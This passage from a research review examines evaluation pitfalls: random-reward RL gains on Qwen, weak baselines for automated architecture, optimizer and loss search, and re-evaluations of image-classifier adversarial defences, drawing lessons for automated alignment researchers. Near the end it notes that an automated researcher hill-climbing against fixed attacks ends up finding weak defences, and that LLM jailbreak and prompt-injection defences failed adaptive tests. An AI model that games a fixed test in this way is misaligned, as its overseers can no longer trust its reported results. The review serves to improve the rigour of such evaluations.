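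Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found almost the reverse. In their runs, clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and the model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that GRPO with random rewards raised the score with one random seed and lowered it with another, while scores stayed flat with two algorithms that don't clip. With so much variation between seeds, a few runs on each side aren't enough to tell whether clipping is the cause.

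### Test problems in the training data

Qwen may also have been trained on the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. The rates for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly. This is strong evidence of contamination, meaning that many MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's pretraining data.

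Shao and colleagues' own results also suggest this. On the 2024 AIME competition, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for rewarding correct answers. On the 2025 competition, whose problems were written after the models' training cutoff, every reward other than the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. However, each test has only 30 problems, so 4.5 points is between one and two problems.

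To test whether contamination was the cause, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic expressions from whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and tested it on 300 others. Rewarding accuracy produced steady improvement on both 5-step and 10-step problems. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on the 5-step problems that faded on the 10-step ones, and rewarding the opposite of accuracy made performance collapse.

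Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500. But besides removing contamination, their new test changed the task and the reward. The new task was long decimal arithmetic, where Qwen's habits may be less useful than in competition mathematics, and the new accuracy reward gave partial credit for answers close to the right one. A better comparison would use new competition-style problems, matched to MATH-500 in topic and difficulty, with the original rewards.

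The two explanations also overlap. Some of Qwen's answers to the incomplete problems contained working Python code, so it may have learned the coding habit from published solutions to these problems. Shao and colleagues report that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which is evidence against pure recall of answers. It stopped using code when they retold the same problem as a different story. So the model may have memorised ways of solving certain kinds of problem as well as particular answers.

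*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorised answers inside the models' layers. It classifies a question as leaked if a model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes much of what the experiment is meant to show.

### A starting score that was too low

Part of the 21.4-point gain may not have come from training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on this kind of reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and argued that most had scored the untrained model too low. They compared the 49.4% that *Spurious Rewards* reported for the untrained model with the 64.3% that Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured for the same model on the same test in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*.

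Prompts affect this model's scores surprisingly strongly. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao and colleagues, reports that a prompt unrelated to mathematics raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as training with coin-toss rewards did. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the fixed wording placed around each question, substantially lowered the untrained model's score. They attribute much of the apparent improvement from training to the model getting used to the template.

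Random rewards may have added more than the 6.5 points between 64.3% and the trained model's 70.8%, because a better prompt might also have raised the trained model's score. To measure the gain, researchers would need to give both models the same choice of prompts, pick the best prompt for each on a separate set of problems, and then compare their scores.

### Gains outside Qwen

Later experiments showed that random rewards can also improve a model outside the Qwen family. Chen, Li and colleagues used them to train a Llama model that had already learned from a stronger reasoning model's answers. In one run without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and the score fell sharply. They argue that stronger models benefit more because most of their solutions are correct, so random rewards do less damage. They also say that both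 the original Llama model and the reasoning model show contamination on MATH-500, so this result doesn't rule out contamination as an explanation.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They used newly generated arithmetic word problems and OLMo 2, one of the families that random rewards had failed to help. They trained copies of the model saved at different points in its development. The copy from the end of general pretraining gained 4.3 points on average from random rewards. The next copy, which had also been trained on a small amount of more specialised data, started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points on average. Four of its eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

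So leaked test problems aren't necessary for the effect. The specialised data may still have contained many problems of the same kind, which would prepare the model without giving away any answers. The effect was also erratic across twelve copies from this later stage. The average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three gained more than 10.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve the problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. One of 32 runs still raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. This suggests that the training mainly made the model better at using skills it already had. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned only a more reliable way of producing answers.

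*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also attributes such surprising results to the match between model and task, measured by how often an untrained model solves a problem at least once in several attempts.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, calls the cause an open question because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The original observation is better established, since Wu and colleagues reproduced both the gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the lack of gains on Llama. Contamination probably explains much of the gain on MATH-500, but it can't explain the OLMo results. Both results fit a more general explanation, that some models score well below their ability on a given test and almost any training can narrow the gap. Memorised problems or a poor prompt can cause such a gap.

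### Placebos for training methods

Random rewards work like the placebo in a drug trial, which shows how many patients would have improved without the active ingredient. Here the supposed active ingredient is the information about which answers are correct. Random rewards replace this information with noise but keep the prompts, the training problems and the updates to the model. The later version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such controls for reinforcement learning methods.

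An ordinary ablation that removed the reward would have missed the problem. When Shao and colleagues set the chance of a reward to zero, every solution had the same reward, so every advantage was zero and the model learned nothing. Compared with that run, correct-answer rewards seem responsible for the whole 29.1-point gain, but they beat rewards assigned by coin toss by only 7.7 points.

Correct answers may have contributed more than those 7.7 points. Under correct-answer rewards, the model's use of code rose at first, then fell as it got better at solving problems in plain language, so it may have improved in a different way than it did under random rewards. The random-reward result shows only that a gain of about 20 points on this model and test is not evidence of a useful reward.

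A set of answers meant to be wrong can also contain correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the "wrong" answers from *Spurious Rewards* and found that about 16% were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and the checking program had also failed to recognise correct answers written in a different form. After Zhu and Kang removed these, rewarding wrong answers worked no better than format rewards. It scored 9 points below rewarding correct answers on MATH-500, compared with 5 points below in the original study.

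A placebo is most informative when researchers also run it on a second model family. They then have four results, from two rewards on two families. These invented gains, in percentage points, show how to read the main patterns:

| Family A, real reward | Family A, placebo | Family B, real reward | Family B, placebo | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | +1 | +15 | 0 | The reward helps both families |
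| +20 | +1 | +1 | 0 | The reward helps, but depends on something that A has and B lacks |
| +20 | +18 | +1 | 0 | A improves under almost any training, and there is little sign that the reward helps |
| +20 | +18 | +15 | 0 | The reward helps B; A is a poor model to test it on |
| +20 | +18 | +15 | +14 | Both families improve without the information in the reward |

A researcher who tested only family A without a placebo would see +20 every time. Adding a second family without a placebo is not enough either, because both families can improve for reasons unrelated to the reward. The results of correct-answer rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and OLMo2-7B come closest to the pattern in which the reward helps family B and family A is a poor test.

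The same design would suit the April weak-to-strong study, whose teacher and student were both Qwen models. The placebo would be the teacher's labels, shuffled among the training items.

One placebo run is too few. If half of all placebo runs produce a large gain, as with Mao and colleagues' best OLMo copy, a single run has a 50% chance of showing no large gain, which could make a useless reward look effective. With five runs, the chance that none shows a large gain falls to about 3%.

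## Architectures, optimizers and loss functions found by automated search

A search algorithm can be tested against a placebo, which is a random choice from the same options. If networks picked at random do as well as the ones the algorithm picked, the algorithm contributed little. Researchers made this comparison in 2019 for programs that design neural networks. Those programs worked much as AARs do now, trying many candidates on a small testbed that took little compute to run, and people then used the winner on something larger.

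### Architecture search against random choice

In neural architecture search, a program chooses how to connect the parts of a network. It usually designs one small block, called a cell, from operations such as convolutions of different sizes, and the full network stacks many copies of that cell. Training every candidate at full size would take too much computation, so the search uses a proxy. DARTS, a leading method from 2018, searched with networks of 8 cells on the CIFAR-10 images and then built the final network from 20. All candidates also shared one set of weights during the search, so the program never trained most of them separately.

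Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, noticed how weak the usual baselines were. The developers of DARTS had compared it with 8 random designs on one benchmark and 24 on the other, and the developers of ENAS, a rival method, had used a single random design. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computing as DARTS and let it abandon poor designs early, so it could try more than 300 designs on one benchmark and 700 on the other. Lower numbers are better in both columns:

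| Method | Penn Treebank text (perplexity) | CIFAR-10 images (average error) |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline from the DARTS paper | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76% |

The better baseline cut DARTS's lead on text from 3.7 to 0.7 and roughly halved its lead on images. The best random method beat DARTS on text, but that result was also partly luck. Li and Talwalkar had tried four versions of the method, and when they repeated the best one with new seeds, its score worsened from 55.5 to 56.5.

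They also found that short training runs can rank designs wrongly. Of four designs that DARTS produced for CIFAR-10, the one that ranked first after 100 passes through the data came last after 600.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, extended the comparison to eight search methods and five image datasets. For each method and dataset, they trained eight random designs and eight searched designs in the same way. The searched designs had higher average accuracy in 27 of the 40 comparisons. On CIFAR-10, where the methods' developers had tuned their settings, seven of the eight methods beat random choice. On the other four datasets, the searched designs did better in only 20 of 32 comparisons, which suggests that the developers had partly fitted their methods to CIFAR-10.

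The gains were also small. The best method improved on random choice by 0.69 percentage points on CIFAR-10, whereas tricks such as longer training and stronger data augmentation added more than three points. When Yang and colleagues trained 214 random designs from the DARTS options, every one scored between 96.2% and 97.6%, so most of the accuracy came from how people had chosen those options.

The scores were so close together that changing the random seed reversed the order of about a quarter of all pairs of designs. Changing the number of cells reversed slightly fewer. Yang and colleagues treat this as evidence that a ranking from a shallow proxy does not carry over to a deeper network, but most of the reversals could be noise, since a new seed alone produces as many. They would have needed several seeds at each depth to separate the effect of depth from noise.

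### A setting that should grow with the model

Even without noise or weak baselines, a search on a small proxy model can correctly find the best setting for that model but the wrong one for a large model.

Data augmentation alters training images, for example by rotating them or changing their colours, to give a model more variety. AutoAugment automatically learned which alterations to apply, how often and how strongly. Researchers typically ran such searches with a small model or part of a dataset. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2019), in *RandAugment*, tested whether the results should transfer to larger models and full datasets. They trained networks of seven widths on CIFAR-10 with many strengths of alteration, and found that wider networks did best with stronger alterations. The best strength also rose with the amount of training data. This was surprising because small datasets normally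 need more protection against overfitting. Cubuk and colleagues suggest that strong alterations obscure too much of the limited information in a small dataset.

RandAugment, an alternative to AutoAugment, has only two settings, N and M. It applies N alterations to each image, picked at random from a list of 14, all at the same strength M. That leaves about 100 possible policies, compared with 10³² for AutoAugment, so researchers can try a few directly on the full-size task.

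| Model and dataset | Standard augmentation | AutoAugment | RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet, CIFAR-10 | 97.3% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.3% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| EfficientNet-B7, ImageNet | 84.0% | 84.4% | 85.0% |

AutoAugment was a genuine improvement, since it beat standard augmentation on all three models. But RandAugment, which chooses alterations at random, did just as well on the first two, so the details AutoAugment's search had learned contributed little. RandAugment did better only on EfficientNet-B7, the strongest of the three, where an augmentation strength learned on a small proxy should be furthest from the best one. Cubuk and colleagues did give RandAugment an advantage by tuning it for each task while keeping AutoAugment's policy fixed. AutoAugment was still slightly ahead on object detection.

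An alignment method can fail to transfer for the same reason. If an AAR tunes the weight of a penalty on a two-billion-parameter model, the penalty may be a sound idea even if that weight is wrong for a larger model. Allowing a small, fixed amount of retuning in the transfer test would show whether the method fails only because of the weight.

### Transformer changes in one codebase

Most proposed changes to the Transformer, the standard design for language models, have not been adopted. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) reimplemented more than 40 of them in one codebase, using models of about 223 million parameters where possible and keeping nearly all training settings the same. Most changes did not help. Those that did were usually minor, such as a new activation function, made the model larger or slower,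 or came from people who had worked in the same codebase.

A gain that appears only in its inventors' code may depend on an incidental feature of the testbed, or Narang and colleagues may have implemented the method badly. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new implementations, and the six who replied all confirmed that they were correct.

A stronger objection is that the shared settings suited the standard Transformer. Narang and colleagues tested this on one variant, the Universal Transformer, which reuses the same layer repeatedly. The best of 25 configurations reduced its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the standard model's 2.182. They argue that a useful change should work without special tuning. But tuning closed about 60% of the gap, so it could have put a method that started closer ahead of the standard model.

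The study included two products of automated search. The Evolved Transformer, which came from an evolutionary search, matched the standard model on translation but did much worse at summarising articles (10.8 against 17.8 on the usual measure). Swish, an activation function, did slightly worse than the standard one in pretraining. Yet Swish is now part of most leading open language models, because it survives inside SwiGLU, a layer that people designed by hand. SwiGLU multiplies two transformations of its input, after passing one of them through Swish. The final pretraining losses show how much Swish contributes:

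| Layer | Final loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Standard layer | 1.838 |
| Swish in the standard layer | 1.847 |
| Multiplied transformations, no activation function | 1.798 |
| Multiplied transformations with Swish (SwiGLU) | 1.789 |

Removing Swish, the function that the search discovered, leaves about four-fifths of SwiGLU's gain, so the multiplication that people added matters much more than Swish.

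Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 19 mostly newer changes on models with 1.2 billion parameters. From three runs of the baseline, they estimated the noise at about 0.2 points of average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. Six changes appeared to help, six did harm, and seven fell within the noise. After a correction for testing 19 changes, only two of the six improvements remained significant, and one of those, HybridNorm, failed to train at three billion parameters with any of the three seeds.

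Even two survivors may be too many, because the correction treats a noise estimate from three runs as if it were exact. The other survivor, Softpick, also had three runs, and comparing them directly with the baseline gave a p-value of 0.0053. Multiplied by 19, that is 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

On the other hand, all seven promising changes that finished training at three billion parameters beat the baseline at that size. One of them was ReLU², an activation function found by automated search, which gained 0.5 points at the smaller size and 0.9 at the larger. Two of the seven had been within the noise at the smaller size but gained more than a point at the larger. The benefits of these changes may grow with model size. But Zhao and colleagues trained the larger baseline only once, and if that run scored low by chance, all seven changes would look better than they are. One or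 two more baseline runs would show which explanation is right.

The choice of measure also mattered. One change to the attention mechanism raised pretraining loss by only 2.4% but cut benchmark accuracy by 16 points, so anyone who looked only at the loss would have missed the worst failure in the study.

### Lion and the search that overfitted

The usual optimizer for adjusting a model's weights, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every weight. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched for a better rule in four stages:

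1. They started from AdamW, written as a short program. The search repeatedly copied a good program and inserted, deleted or changed a line.
2. It scored each new program on a proxy task that took less than 20 minutes on one chip.
3. The researchers tested promising programs on tasks about 10 times larger, then 100 times larger, and dropped any that failed to beat the baseline.
4. They removed lines that made little or no difference to the result.

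The third stage was necessary because the searches overfitted. The score on the proxy kept rising while performance on a task 500 times larger got worse, and in half of 50 searches this divergence began early. The researchers wanted to use the optimizer on tasks that could be more than 10,000 times larger than the proxy.

The result was Lion, which keeps only one running average, m:

change = sign(0.9 × m + 0.1 × gradient)

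new weight = weight − learning rate × (change + decay × weight)

new m = 0.99 × m + 0.01 × gradient

The sign function returns +1 or −1, so apart from the decay term, every weight moves by the same amount. The program the search produced also contained an arcsine, a hyperbolic cosine and a step that clipped the gradient. The researchers removed all three. The hyperbolic cosine had no effect, and they saw no loss of quality without the other two.

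Chen, Liang and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for both Lion and its competitors. On ImageNet, Lion raised the accuracy of one image model from 75.5% to 77.4%, and the gain was slightly larger on the rebuilt ImageNet test set. Two optimizers from an earlier automated search, PowerSign and AddSign, did worse than AdamW in the same study. On small text datasets, Lion trained language models up to twice as fast as AdamW. But on 1.6 trillion tokens of text, models trained with Lion predicted text no better than those trained with the standard optimizer, although they did slightly better on benchmarks. This large-scale result, which the researchers reported openly, turned out to be the best guide to Lion's later performance.

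### Equal tuning

By 2025, many new optimizers promised to train language models twice as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW and Lion, after tuning each one thoroughly. They changed one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until nothing helped. They measured speed by data:

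speedup = tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss / tokens the new optimizer needs

If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens to reach a loss that another optimizer reaches with 10 billion, the speedup is 1.4.

Many earlier papers had taken AdamW's learning rate from the recipe for GPT-3. On a model with 100 million parameters, tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer with no advantage could therefore have seemed twice as fast as AdamW simply because its inventors had tuned it. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best ones were only about 1.1 times as fast, and their advantage no longer showed up on benchmarks, where AdamW averaged 67.2% and Muon, one of the fastest optimizers, averaged 67.0%.

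Optimizers that are tuned equally well may need different settings. Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so a test that used the same value for both would put one of them at a disadvantage. The loss curves of two optimizers can also cross several times towards the end of training, so researchers who compare them halfway through may pick the wrong one.

Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW, and sometimes slightly faster, but it fell further behind as models grew. This is close to what its inventors saw on their largest text collection. Lion still needs less memory than AdamW, and Google had put it into a production system for search advertising by 2023. Wen, Hall and colleagues report that AdamW remained the standard for pretraining language models in 2025, and that the notable exception was Kimi K2, which used a variant of Muon.

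Their ranking may also depend on batch size. Another team found that two other optimizers beat Muon, and Wen, Hall and colleagues think this is mainly because that team trained on much smaller batches. Lion is sensitive to batch size too. In its inventors' ImageNet tests, Lion did best with batches of 4,096 images, while AdamW did best with 256.

The Transformer studies held settings fixed, while the optimizer study tuned everything, and the two approaches suit different questions. Fixed settings show whether a change helps someone who drops it into an existing recipe, but they favour whichever method the recipe was made for. To find out which of two methods is better, researchers need to give both the same tuning budget. This is harder with an automated search, because the search is itself a form of tuning. An AAR that has refined its method over 150 attempts has given it an advantage that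 a baseline with default settings never had.

### DiscoPOP

The closest forerunner of the AAR studies dates from 2024. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 invent loss functions for preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of replies that people have ranked. The standard method, direct preference optimization (DPO), depends on one quantity:

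ρ = log(P(chosen) / P₀(chosen)) − log(P(rejected) / P₀(rejected))

P is the probability that the model being trained gives a reply, and P₀ is that probability before training. If ρ is positive, the model has moved towards the chosen reply. The DPO loss is log(1 + e^(−βρ)), where β controls how far the model moves from its starting point.

GPT-4 wrote a new loss as code, saw how well it scored, and tried again. Lu and colleagues used each of about 100 losses to train a seven-billion-parameter Gemma model, and scored the model on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates replies out of 10. They then tested the best losses on other tasks:

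| Loss | MT-Bench (used in the search) | AlpacaEval, wins against GPT-4 | The same, adjusted for length | Summaries, wins against human choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, trained by the researchers | 7.888 | 11.2% | 12.8% | 88.3% |
| DPO, official released model | 7.810 | 12.0% | 14.7% | Not reported |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.7% | 11.4% | 84.7% |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.1% | 14.9% | 88.5% |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.2% | 14.8% | 87.6% |

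DBAQL scored highest in the search but did worse than DPO on both held-out tasks. Its lead on MT-Bench was 0.090, and the two DPO models differed by almost as much (0.078), so chance could account for most of the lead.

DiscoPOP had ranked only sixth of the seven discovered losses that the researchers reported. They singled it out partly for its unusual shape, but they had already seen the held-out results, so those tests became validation data for that choice. Its lead on AlpacaEval is two points, with a standard error of about one point on each score. After the adjustment for length, it is level with the official DPO model. In a further task, writing positive film reviews, DiscoPOP did better than DPO at low values of β. These results show that DiscoPOP is competitive with DPO, but they don't establish that it is better.

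DiscoPOP also depends on a detail of the testbed. It blends the DPO loss with an exponential one:

loss = (1 − s) × log(1 + e^(−βρ)) + s × e^(−βρ)

The weight s rises from 0 to 1 as βρ increases, and equals one half when training starts at ρ = 0. The exponential loss is higher than the DPO loss at that point, so shifting weight onto it raises the total. With the published constants, this increase is larger than the fall in the two losses themselves, so the first updates push the model slightly towards the rejected reply. The model usually recovers. However, the search had kept β at 0.05 throughout, and on the film reviews, training failed when β was 0.01 or lower, or 2.5 or higher. At 0.01, the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews.

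These tests all come from the team that ran the search. A convincing independent comparison would fix the formula, tune β and the learning rate equally for DiscoPOP and DPO, and use other base models and several seeds. Another option is to run the search without language models, so that the language data cannot influence it. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a loss discovered on simulated movement tasks and only then applied to language models.

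### Simplicity and scale

The techniques that lasted are simple. SwiGLU changes one layer, RandAugment has two settings, and Lion fits in three lines. Other people can reimplement a short rule correctly and see which part produces the improvement. A short rule also has little capacity to fit the quirks of a test set. But simple techniques may have lasted partly because they are easy to adopt. Simplicity isn't sufficient either, since PowerSign and AddSign came from a search that allowed only small formulas and still lost to AdamW. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers, praises Lion's readability but says that discovered optimizers need especially careful validation across model sizes.

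About 70% of the lines in the programs evolved by the search behind Lion had no effect, and the researchers had to cut the rest down by hand to get a simple rule. In the August study of AARs, methods also grew more complex as the runs went on. Deleting components from a winning method one at a time, and keeping only those whose removal lowers the score on a larger model, would simplify the method and also serve as an ablation.

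Small tests seem more reliable for rejecting bad ideas than for ranking good ones. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the methods that helped at 1.2 billion parameters also helped at three billion if they finished training, but their order changed completely, and the top method fell to sixth. DiscoPOP's search and the shortened DARTS runs also put the wrong candidate first. Researchers who try only a leaderboard's top method on a larger model may therefore discard a better one. Lion's developers avoided this by testing each program at the next size if it beat the baseline.

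## Image-classifier defences that failed stronger tests

Trying a method on a larger model or a new dataset can expose a fluke, but security researchers design tests specifically to make a method fail. In 2018 and 2020, two teams re-evaluated 22 published defences, nearly all of them for image classifiers, and found that 20 gave less protection than their developers had reported.

### Scoring a defence against known attacks

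An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In a photograph, the change can be too small for a person to notice. To score a defence, researchers first limit how much an attacker can change each image. For CIFAR-10, a common limit is 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel. The researchers then run attacks, which are programs that search within the limit for a version of each test image that the model misclassifies. Robust accuracy is the share of images the model still gets right.

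A model is truly robust on an image only if it gets every allowed version right. Nobody can check them all, so in practice an image counts as safe if the attacks found no misclassified version. Apart from sampling noise, this means that:

measured robust accuracy ≥ true robust accuracy

When an attack misses altered images that the classifier gets wrong, the error always makes the defence look more robust than it is. Only a better search reduces this error; testing more images does not. A defence that removes the misclassified versions can get the same score as one that merely hides them from the usual attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that a few hundred or thousand random samples are enough to estimate average performance, but not worst-case performance.

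### Two re-evaluations

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Most attacks rely on the gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would raise or lower the model's error. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient missing, random or misleading, so these attacks failed even though altered images that would fool the model still existed. Attacks adapted to this problem fully overcame six of the seven defences and partly overcame the other.

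Athalye and colleagues recommend adaptive testing, in which the tester designs the attack after the defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences whose developers tested them this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet Tramèr and colleagues weakened all thirteen of the newer defences they re-evaluated, one of which was for speech recognition. The developers of twelve confirmed the results.

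Some of the defences in both studies included adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images. These are some of the results:

| Year of re-evaluation | Defence | Robust accuracy, as reported | Robust accuracy, re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| 2018 | PixelDefend, which cleans up images before classifying them | 46% | 9% |
| 2018 | Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
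| 2018 | Adversarial training alone | 46% | 47% |
| 2018 | Cascade adversarial training | 16% | 15% |
| 2020 | k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% |
| 2020 | Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% |
| 2020 | Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% |
| 2020 | Mixup inference | 57% | 43.9% |
| 2020 | Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% |

The rows are not comparable with each other because they use different datasets and limits. The last column also doesn't show how much each defence contributed. The model scored 43.9% with mixup inference and 42.5% without it, so the defence added 1.4 points, compared with the 14.5 points calculated from its developers' figures.

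Adding some defences to adversarial training made models less robust than adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding reduced robust accuracy from 47% to 30%, and ME-Net reduced it from over 40% to 32%. These defences probably also weakened the attacks used in training, so the models were trained on easy examples and remained vulnerable to harder ones.

### Why the first evaluations failed

Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known tools that were also available to the developers. They found that developers had often reused a test designed for an earlier defence, stopped the search for an attack too soon, or given the search a goal that didn't quite match a successful attack. A few had made programming errors. Three of the thirteen papers had no real adaptive test.

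Some of the published results should have looked suspicious. The paper on the error-correcting defence reported nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each pixel by half the full brightness range. Changes that large can turn every photograph into the same grey square, and with ten equally common categories, no classifier can label more than 10% of identical squares correctly. The attacker's search for damaging changes had evidently failed, but the paper cited the accuracy curve as evidence of genuine robustness.

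Athalye and colleagues had listed five warning signs of this kind. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers then began to treat the list as a sufficient test, although some faulty defences show none of the signs. A fixed collection of attacks has the same weakness. Tramèr and colleagues propose an informal rule that, for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. An AAR that hill-climbs against a fixed collection is searching for such defences, even if nobody intends it.

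The researchers chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so their failures don't show that every defence fails. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested a broader set of 49 published models with the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for 48 of them, but the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for only 13 and 30 points for eight. About three-quarters of the published figures were therefore roughly right, at least against these attacks. AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. It reduced the accuracy of one k-winners-take-all model only to 18.5%, whereas Tramèr and colleagues reduced that of a similar model to 0.16%.

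AutoAttack became the standard test for *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard set up because developers' own evaluations often overestimated robustness.

### Adversarial training and certified defences

Adversarial training held up much better. The version that both teams used as a reference comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They looked for model weights θ that minimise the error on the worst allowed version of each image:

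minimise over θ: average over images of [ max over allowed changes δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and the loss measures how wrong the model is. In each round of training, an attack searches for the change that raises the loss most, and the model then learns to classify the changed image correctly. On CIFAR-10, the trained model got 87.3% of ordinary images right and 45.8% under the strongest attack the researchers tried. They published the model and invited others to attack it. AutoAttack later lowered the model's accuracy under attack from 47.0% to 44.0%, a small drop compared with those above.

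The choice of attack during training was crucial. When Mądry and colleagues trained a model against a quick, weak attack with the usual limit on changes to the image, it learned to handle only the narrow range of changes that attack produced and had no resistance to stronger attacks.

Later versions are better but still imperfect. The most robust CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has a robust accuracy of 75.3%. It classifies 93.6% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model. Across four benchmarks, defended models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than undefended models of the same or a similar design. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds that adversarial training scales poorly to large models and does not protect against kinds of change absent from training.

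A defence with good average robustness can also be weak on some images. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, mislabelled 1% of the training images, choosing ones close to the border between two categories. After adversarial training, a small change to the image restored the true label for 91.1% of the images whose wrong labels the model had learned. An ordinary attack fooled the model on only 36.8% of the images it had classified correctly. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a cat labelled as a dog still looks like a cat, so its true label may be easy to restore. But the gap suggests that robustness varies greatly from image to image.

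A certified defence comes with a proof that no allowed change to a given image alters the classifier's answer:

f(x + δ) = y for every change δ no larger than ε

The proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, although for some methods it holds only with high probability. Jung and Szyller note that a single counterexample within the limit would refute such a claim. A robust accuracy of 47% already allows for failures on 53% of images, so a single failure does not refute it. The main drawback of the proofs is that they cover so little. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, randomised smoothing, a common certified method, typically guarantees protection against only the smallest of the changes that people fail to notice. A proof also needs an exact description of the allowed inputs, which researchers can write for pixel changes but not for every way of wording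 a harmful request.

Nearly all the failed defences stated an exact limit on changes to an image too, so a clear claim did not ensure that a defence worked. Adversarial training trains the classifier on the worst misclassified images an attack can find, and certification proves that none exist within that limit, whereas many of the failed defences only made such images harder to find. Adversarial training also leaves the classifier in a standard form, with no extra parts that could disrupt a test.

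A weak defence can still have an honest evaluation. Cascade adversarial training achieved only 16% robust accuracy, compared with over 70% for the original form of adversarial training under the same perturbation limit. But its claim held up because its inventors had already tested it with a strong attack.

### Adaptive tests for alignment methods

The failed defences' gains depended on the choice of attacks used to test them, which made them exploits that new data of the same kind would not have exposed. If someone had collected fresh photographs, as Recht and colleagues did for ordinary classifiers, and run the original attacks on them, the defences would probably have scored about as well as before. Bounds on test reuse would not have helped either, because the scores correctly measured how well each defence stopped those attacks.

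Alignment methods that have to withstand an opponent face the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that many defences of language models against jailbreaks and prompt injection also failed once the tests were adapted to them. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds that privacy researchers also kept using fixed attacks to test defences against the reconstruction of a model's training data, and so underestimated how much the models leaked.

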